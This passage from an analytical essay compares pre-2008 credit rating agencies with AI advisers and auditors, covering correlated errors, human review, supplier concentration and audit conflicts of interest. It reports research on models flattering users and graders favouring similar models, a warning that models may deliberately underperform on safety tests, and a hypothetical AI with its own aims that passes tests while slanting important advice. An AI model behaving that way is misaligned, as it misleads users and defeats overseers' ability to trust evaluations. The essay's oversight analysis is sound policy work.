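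Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so they built a measure of similarity that adjusts for this. They found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. When they used one model to grade another's answers, the grader tended to give higher scores to models similar to itself, which is a problem for any company that plans to supervise one AI system with another.

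Part of the agreement may be harmless. Test-makers write wrong answers to look plausible, so people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Some answer keys contain errors, and two good models that agree on the correct answer will then both be marked wrong. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since replaced. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that two AI reviewers make independent mistakes just because they come from different companies, and the three rating agencies' mistakes were not independent even though the agencies were separate companies.

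### Whether users reward flattery

Language models often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. If users prefer such answers, a company that sells a more candid model may lose customers.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 leading models people's accounts of their own actions and compared the replies with human responses. The models endorsed the users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

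The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it had served them worse if repairing the relationship was in their interest.

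In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in small-scale tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

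OpenAI reversed the change quickly because the flattery was obvious to millions of people, many of whom complained. A model that was only slightly too agreeable would have drawn fewer complaints and might have kept its good ratings. The experiments and the GPT-4o episode both involved individuals who used a chatbot for themselves. Neither tested the behaviour of a customer such as a lender choosing a credit score, who wants a favourable answer about somebody else for reasons unrelated to vanity.

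## What the ratings episode does and does not show about AI advisers

Many people would trust an AI system sooner if it only gave advice, and their reason is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to judge loan applications, and the system is wrong about 2% of them. If it approves loans by itself, the bank makes a wrong decision 2% of the time. If it only recommends, a loan officer can catch some of its errors:

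wrong decisions = adviser's error rate × share of its errors that the person misses

An officer who catches 80% of the system's errors cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.4%. A system acting alone would have to make a fifth as many errors to do as well. Even an officer who catches only one error in ten improves on the system, as long as she rarely overrules it when it is right.

The rating agencies have similarly defended their judgements as mere opinion for a long time, as Euromoney's *Can anything cut the power of the rating agencies* recalls. It also quotes the journalist Thomas Friedman, who said on American television in 1996 that the world had two superpowers, the United States and Moody's. The United States could destroy you with bombs and Moody's by downgrading your bonds, he said, and he wasn't sure which was more powerful. Friedman was exaggerating, but he did not think a power that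 only publishes opinions was obviously weaker than one that acts.

### Where the argument failed for ratings

The agencies really did only advise. The argument failed because of the position of the people who were supposed to decide.

Those people have to be free to disagree, and the rules mainly restricted disagreement with low ratings. No capital rule forced a bank to buy a particular AAA security, so a bank that distrusted mortgage CDOs in 2006 could lawfully avoid them, though it would earn less than competitors that bought them. But a savings institution could not lawfully keep a bond that an agency had cut to junk, even if it thought the bond was sound.

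Inflated ratings therefore did damage during the boom because investors mostly bought securities they could have refused. After July 2007, downgrades did damage partly because rules forced investors to sell bonds they might otherwise have kept. In the formula, an investor who spots an error but has to follow the advice anyway counts as having missed it.

The person who decides also has to be able to recognise bad advice. CalPERS could not see what its investment vehicles held, and the Australian councils could not have reproduced S&P's analysis. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic raise a similar concern about AI. They argue that even a system that only makes recommendations can change what people do, because people who can't match its reasoning may revise their own without any rule requiring them to.

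Better AI advisers may not make decisions much safer if people check their advice less carefully as they improve. Suppose an adviser's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but its users come to trust it so much that they catch 10% of its errors instead of 80%. Wrong decisions then fall only from 2% to 1.8%.

The ratings episode is a counterexample to the general claim that an adviser needs less trust because a person decides. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that an adviser needs less trust where people can spot its errors, may legally depart from its advice and lose little by doing so. One counterexample can't show how often AI advisers will work under those conditions.

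### One adviser for a thousand institutions

The formula describes a single bank, but regulators also have to consider how errors are spread across many. Suppose 1,000 institutions face the same question, such as whether a type of mortgage security is safe, and each follows an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time. If every institution has its own adviser and the errors are independent, about 20 institutions will go wrong on average, and more than 40 will do so only about once in 50,000 tries. If all 1,000 share one adviser, there is a 2% chance that they all go wrong together.

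| Independent advisers | Average number wrong | Chance that more than 40 are wrong | Chance that more than 200 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 5, each serving 200 institutions | 20 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.002% | Practically zero |

The average is the same in every row, so a regulator who checks only the error rate can't tell these arrangements apart. But when 20 institutions lose money on a security, the other 980 can lend to them or buy their assets, whereas when all 1,000 lose money, they all need buyers and none is in a position to buy. Going from one adviser to five makes a failure of 200 institutions fairly common but a failure of all 1,000 almost impossible.

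Human review helps less when institutions share an adviser than it did at the single bank. If reviewers at each of the 1,000 institutions independently catch half the errors, a mistake by the shared adviser still leaves about 500 institutions wrong at once. Reviewers would have to catch 96% of errors to reduce that number to 40. If a rule requires the institutions to follow the adviser, all 1,000 will act on the mistake even if reviewers notice it.

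The example assumes that every institution asks the same question, which makes shared advisers look especially risky. If 1,000 institutions ask one AI system about unrelated matters, its errors may be independent of one another, in which case about 20 institutions will go wrong, as they would with separate advisers. Banks before 2008 fell between these two cases because they held different securities, but the AAA ratings on those securities relied on the same assumptions about mortgages.

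A shared adviser is also easier to correct, since one fix reaches everyone who relies on it. S&P could have corrected its old ratings this way in July 2006, when it tightened its mortgage model, but it did not recheck them with the new version.

### Does AI advice meet the same conditions?

Six conditions made rating errors so damaging. Ratings had automatic consequences under rules and contracts, only a few firms issued them, and those firms made similar mistakes. The mistakes stayed hidden until house prices fell, the agencies faced little liability, and nobody had a replacement ready.

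Most AI advice has no automatic consequences. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease or a rash can ignore the answer, and no rule penalises her for it. Medicare's WISeR pilot is an exception, because its contractors have to follow the technology companies' decisions. Anyone who reads the relevant rule or contract can tell whether a particular AI output has automatic consequences. But nobody has a list of all such contracts, just as nobody had a list of all rating triggers.

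The supply of the most capable models is concentrated. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to high returns to scale and the prohibitive cost of training. Counting vendors can hide the concentration, because a hospital may choose among dozens of products that run on the same few models. Evidence that language models make similar mistakes suggests that AI advisers often do too, although most of it comes from benchmark questions rather than advice that institutions acted on.

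How soon an error shows depends more on the subject than on the adviser. A programmer may learn within minutes that a suggested line of code doesn't work, but a lender may wait years to find out that a loan was bad. It may never become clear whether a patient who went without a treatment needed it. Errors that appear only in a recession are especially easy to miss. If a recession has a 10% chance of starting in any year, an adviser that fails only in recessions has about a one in three chance of going ten years without an error.

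It is largely unsettled how far courts will hold AI companies responsible for advice that other people act on. Lawmakers have an advantage that Congress lacked in 2010, when the agencies refused to accept liability and the securitisation market could not do without their ratings. Where nobody yet depends on an AI adviser, its supplier can't resist liability by threatening to withdraw the service.

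AI advisers are also easier to replace than the rating agencies were, at least for now, because people were doing many of the same jobs until recently. That may change quickly, because an institution that adopts AI to save money on reviewers lets them go and can then no longer fall back on them.

Of the current examples, mortgage credit scores probably come closest to meeting all six conditions. Loan terms depend on them, and they come from two models that use the same three bureaus' files. Their errors are also likely to appear at the same time, when many borrowers lose their jobs. Still, a score is only one factor in a borrower's terms, whereas investors often relied on a AAA rating alone when buying a security.

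### How AI advisers differ from rating agencies

Anyone with access to an AI model can test it on a scale that was never possible with a rating committee. A bank could give a model 10,000 old loan files, compare its answers with how the loans turned out, then change one fact in each file and run them all again. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a random sample of that size will usually give an error rate within about 0.3 percentage points of the true one. Re-rating old securities took staff that S&P said it didn't have, whereas rerunning a model mostly takes computing time.

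But a precise test can still measure the wrong thing. No amount of testing on S&P's loan records could have shown how borrowers would behave when house prices fell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI tests can also be unreliable because developers may have trained a model on the test questions, or the model may deliberately underperform to avoid triggering a safety threshold. Developers also change their systems so often that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Outsiders usually see only a model's answers and rarely, if ever, its training data or internal workings.

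An institution can also pay for AI advice itself, so the party being judged need not choose or pay the adviser. This removes the conflict of interest that the issuer-pays model created. The buyer may still not want the truth, as private letter ratings show.

AI advisers could do more harm than the rating agencies in other ways. Moody's and S&P graded debts, but one general-purpose model can advise on loans, job applicants and medical treatment, so a single flaw could affect several industries. Hadfield and Clark point out that designers can't anticipate or test every use of such a model. They also contrast it with a simple statistical formula that uses three facts about a borrower to predict whether she will repay a loan. Anyone can read that formula, see how it weighs her age and adjust it. A language model has billions of parameters or more, and changing one behaviour is much harder. A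 developer can also update the model for every customer at once, whereas the agencies downgraded their securities in batches over more than a year.

The largest difference between the agencies and an AI adviser is motive. The agencies' bias came from their customers and predictably pushed them towards the ratings that issuers wanted. If an AI system had aims of its own, it could shape its advice to serve them. It could be right on every test and wrong on the few decisions that mattered most to those aims, rather than wrong on a random 2% of questions. Its measured error rate would therefore be a poor guide to the danger.

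The history of ratings doesn't test this possibility, because no agency gave out AAA ratings as part of a plan to bring about the downgrades. It does show that an adviser can influence where others put a great deal of money without being able to act itself, so preventing an AI system from acting would not by itself make it harmless. Judging how likely such a system is, and whether anyone would notice its influence, requires evidence about AI.

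### Lessons for private regulators of AI

Several writers on AI governance have drawn lessons from rating agencies or from auditors with similar conflicts of interest. Most of them focus on the people who assess AI systems, not on AI systems that give advice. An auditor of AI systems resembles a rating agency quite closely, because it examines a company's product and others rely on its conclusion.

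*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would develop its own way of achieving that outcome. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and was employed by a company the scheme would regulate when each of the paper's two versions was written.

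Clark and Hadfield treat the rating agencies as a cautionary tale. They overstate the case when they claim that the congressional inquiry put the blame squarely on the agencies, since it also blamed lenders, regulators and banks. But their main lesson, that private regulators need a strong public supervisor, is well supported. Without one, private regulators may compete by lowering their standards. They cite research by Baghai and Becker, which found that after errors damaged S&P's reputation in one market, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Clark and Hadfield also doubt that the supervision Congress created in 2010 is strong enough. The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings reviews every registered rating agency each year, but its public report doesn't name the agencies that broke the rules, and the office can't bring enforcement cases by itself.

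They also want governments to protect competition, if necessary by limiting each regulator's market share. One objection is the evidence that Moody's and S&P issued higher and less informative ratings where Fitch gained market share. They reply that licensed regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on quality, because a regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence.

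That works only if the government can measure the outcome in time. It can count car accidents every month, but mortgage defaults were rare until 2006, so a rating agency with loose standards would have met its target for years. Hadfield and Clark's example of testing whether AI models could help terrorists make biological weapons has the same difficulty, because nobody wants to learn from an attack which regulator was too lenient. They would instead have an expert panel judge the regulators' methods. That is sensible, but it makes the system depend a good deal on the government's own expertise again.

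Clark and Hadfield's remaining lesson is that a threat to withdraw approval has to be believable. So many rules and contracts relied on ratings that the SEC could hardly have disqualified Moody's. The lesson applies equally to AI advisers. If a thousand insurers process their claims with one system, a regulator that finds a serious fault in it may hesitate to ban it. The case for supervision also applies to AI advisers, because a regulator can check their outputs whether or not it understands the model. The case for competition applies less well, since lenders and insurers could choose whichever adviser gives the most convenient answer.

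### Who pays the people who check AI

AI companies usually choose their own evaluators and negotiate a confidential contract with each. Most of the evaluators' funding comes from philanthropy and the companies. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits under such terms could become a formality, and cite the "rubber stamping" they see in financial auditing before 2008. Their example comes from accounting, but rating agencies had the same conflict of interest because issuers paid for their own ratings.

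They argue that a fee should never depend on an audit's result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. Auditors in other fields often try to earn no more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. A firm that kept to the 15% limit would need at least seven clients, which is hard when there are only a few leading AI developers.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence from other industries that who pays auditors affects what they report. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common pool instead of from the firms they inspected. Car owners who could choose their emissions tester tended to choose lenient ones. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier inspections found that inspectors were easier on sites they had inspected before. The trial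 is stronger evidence than most research on rating agencies because firms were randomly assigned to the two kinds of auditor. But its auditors were measuring pollution, whereas AI auditors often have to agree on what to measure before they can start.

The same paper describes two audits commissioned by companies that sell AI hiring tools. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue controlled publication of its audit and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. Both audits were nominally external, but each company influenced what the public could learn.

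The lesson about payment applies to AI advisers when the supplier earns more from one answer than from another, as the companies in Medicare's pilot do when they refuse a treatment. A supplier that charges a flat fee has less reason to slant its answers, but it still wants the customer to renew.

### When rules act on an AI audit

An audit of an AI system can itself become an embedded output. China already has a standard of this kind. Hadfield and Clark report that it requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. If a tester uses 500 questions of the first kind, a chatbot with a true refusal rate of 94% will pass that part of the test by luck about one time in five. If the developer can repeat the test with new questions, it can engage in rating shopping with a single tester, because the chatbot has about a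 two in three chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to obtain independent evaluations, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the AI Act. But an independent evaluation will add little if the company can drop an evaluator that reports unwelcome findings.

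Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, and hope insurers will reward companies that have them. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how thorough an audit was and how far others can rely on its findings, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit could find serious faults, so a company audited at level 2 may be more dangerous than one audited at level 1.

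A purchasing rule that simply required level 2 could easily miss that distinction. Regulators made a similar mistake when they assumed that AAA securities would be easy to sell, although the agencies had never rated how easily they would sell. A purchaser would need to look at the auditor's conclusions as well as the level.

Evaluators have begun to set their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and RAND, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a company. Disclosure lets readers give less weight to a doubtful audit, but where a law relies on that audit, disclosure doesn't change its legal effect unless the law provides for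 it.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to let institutions depart from an AI system's output if they record their reasons. This gives the decision-maker the freedom that the original argument assumes, but it also lets an institution rationalize a convenient answer. A rule could allow departures only in the cautious direction, as the Basel standard does, but in Medicare's pilot that would protect the budget rather than the patient, because the harm there comes from refusals.

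Rule-makers can also make consequences gradual. If a capital charge rises smoothly with risk, a one-notch rating change matters less, and a small correction doesn't send a thousand institutions to the market on the same day. But some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether Medicare pays for an injection.

Spreading institutions across several AI advisers protects against a shared error only if the advisers make different mistakes, and it can mean that some institutions use worse advisers. Suppose the best adviser is wrong 2% of the time and four others are wrong 4% of the time. If each serves 200 of the 1,000 institutions, an average of 36 get wrong advice, compared with 20 if all of them use the best adviser. Accepting those 16 extra errors may be worthwhile to avoid a day when every institution is wrong, but those given the weaker advisers could reasonably object.

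Insurers, an industry levy or a regulator-run pool could fund auditors. Brundage and colleagues list these options without recommending one, because there is little evidence on which works best, though they want progress by the end of 2026. An insurer that must pay for accidents has good reason to want an accurate audit, but less reason to care about harms its policy doesn't cover. With a pool, whoever assigns the work can favour some auditors or be slow to drop a poor one.

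Governments could do the most sensitive testing themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine systems of auditing, in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that public bodies did more of the work where risks were severe and claims were costly to verify. They recommend that public bodies also do more of the testing that needs access to a model's internal workings. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of staff, and public bodies find it harder to expand quickly or match private salaries. The comparison shows what governments tend to do, but the researchers did not measure whether their greater role made anyone safer.

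Liability would give auditors and AI suppliers a reason to be careful, but it could also make them refuse work or give needlessly cautious answers. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors from some legal risks if they act in good faith and follow established practice. New auditors may need that protection to get started. However, the rating agencies' exemption proved very hard to end, and protection for auditors would be easier to end if it expired on a fixed date.

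Ratings did much of their harm by staying high after the loans had gone bad, so auditors also need to keep their conclusions up to date. Rating agencies still have not fully solved this problem. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) calls the monitoring of existing ratings a key priority. The regulator found good practice in some places and room for improvement in others, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026).

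Brundage and colleagues suggest AI certificates that lapse or drop a level automatically when a system changes significantly. That would stop companies from relying on outdated audits. But if government contracts and insurance policies required the certificate, one software update could put every user of the system in breach on the same day, much as a downgrade triggered terms in MBIA's contracts. A grace period would soften the effect, but it would let people use a system that nobody had rechecked.

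Finally, institutions can keep the ability to work without the AI. An insurer that handles 50,000 claims a year could send a random 1,000 of them to human reviewers who don't see the AI's answer. At $50 a claim, this would cost $50,000, keep some reviewers in practice and give a rough estimate of how often the AI is wrong. It would not reveal errors that the reviewers also make, just as many experienced mortgage analysts would have agreed with the ratings in 2005.
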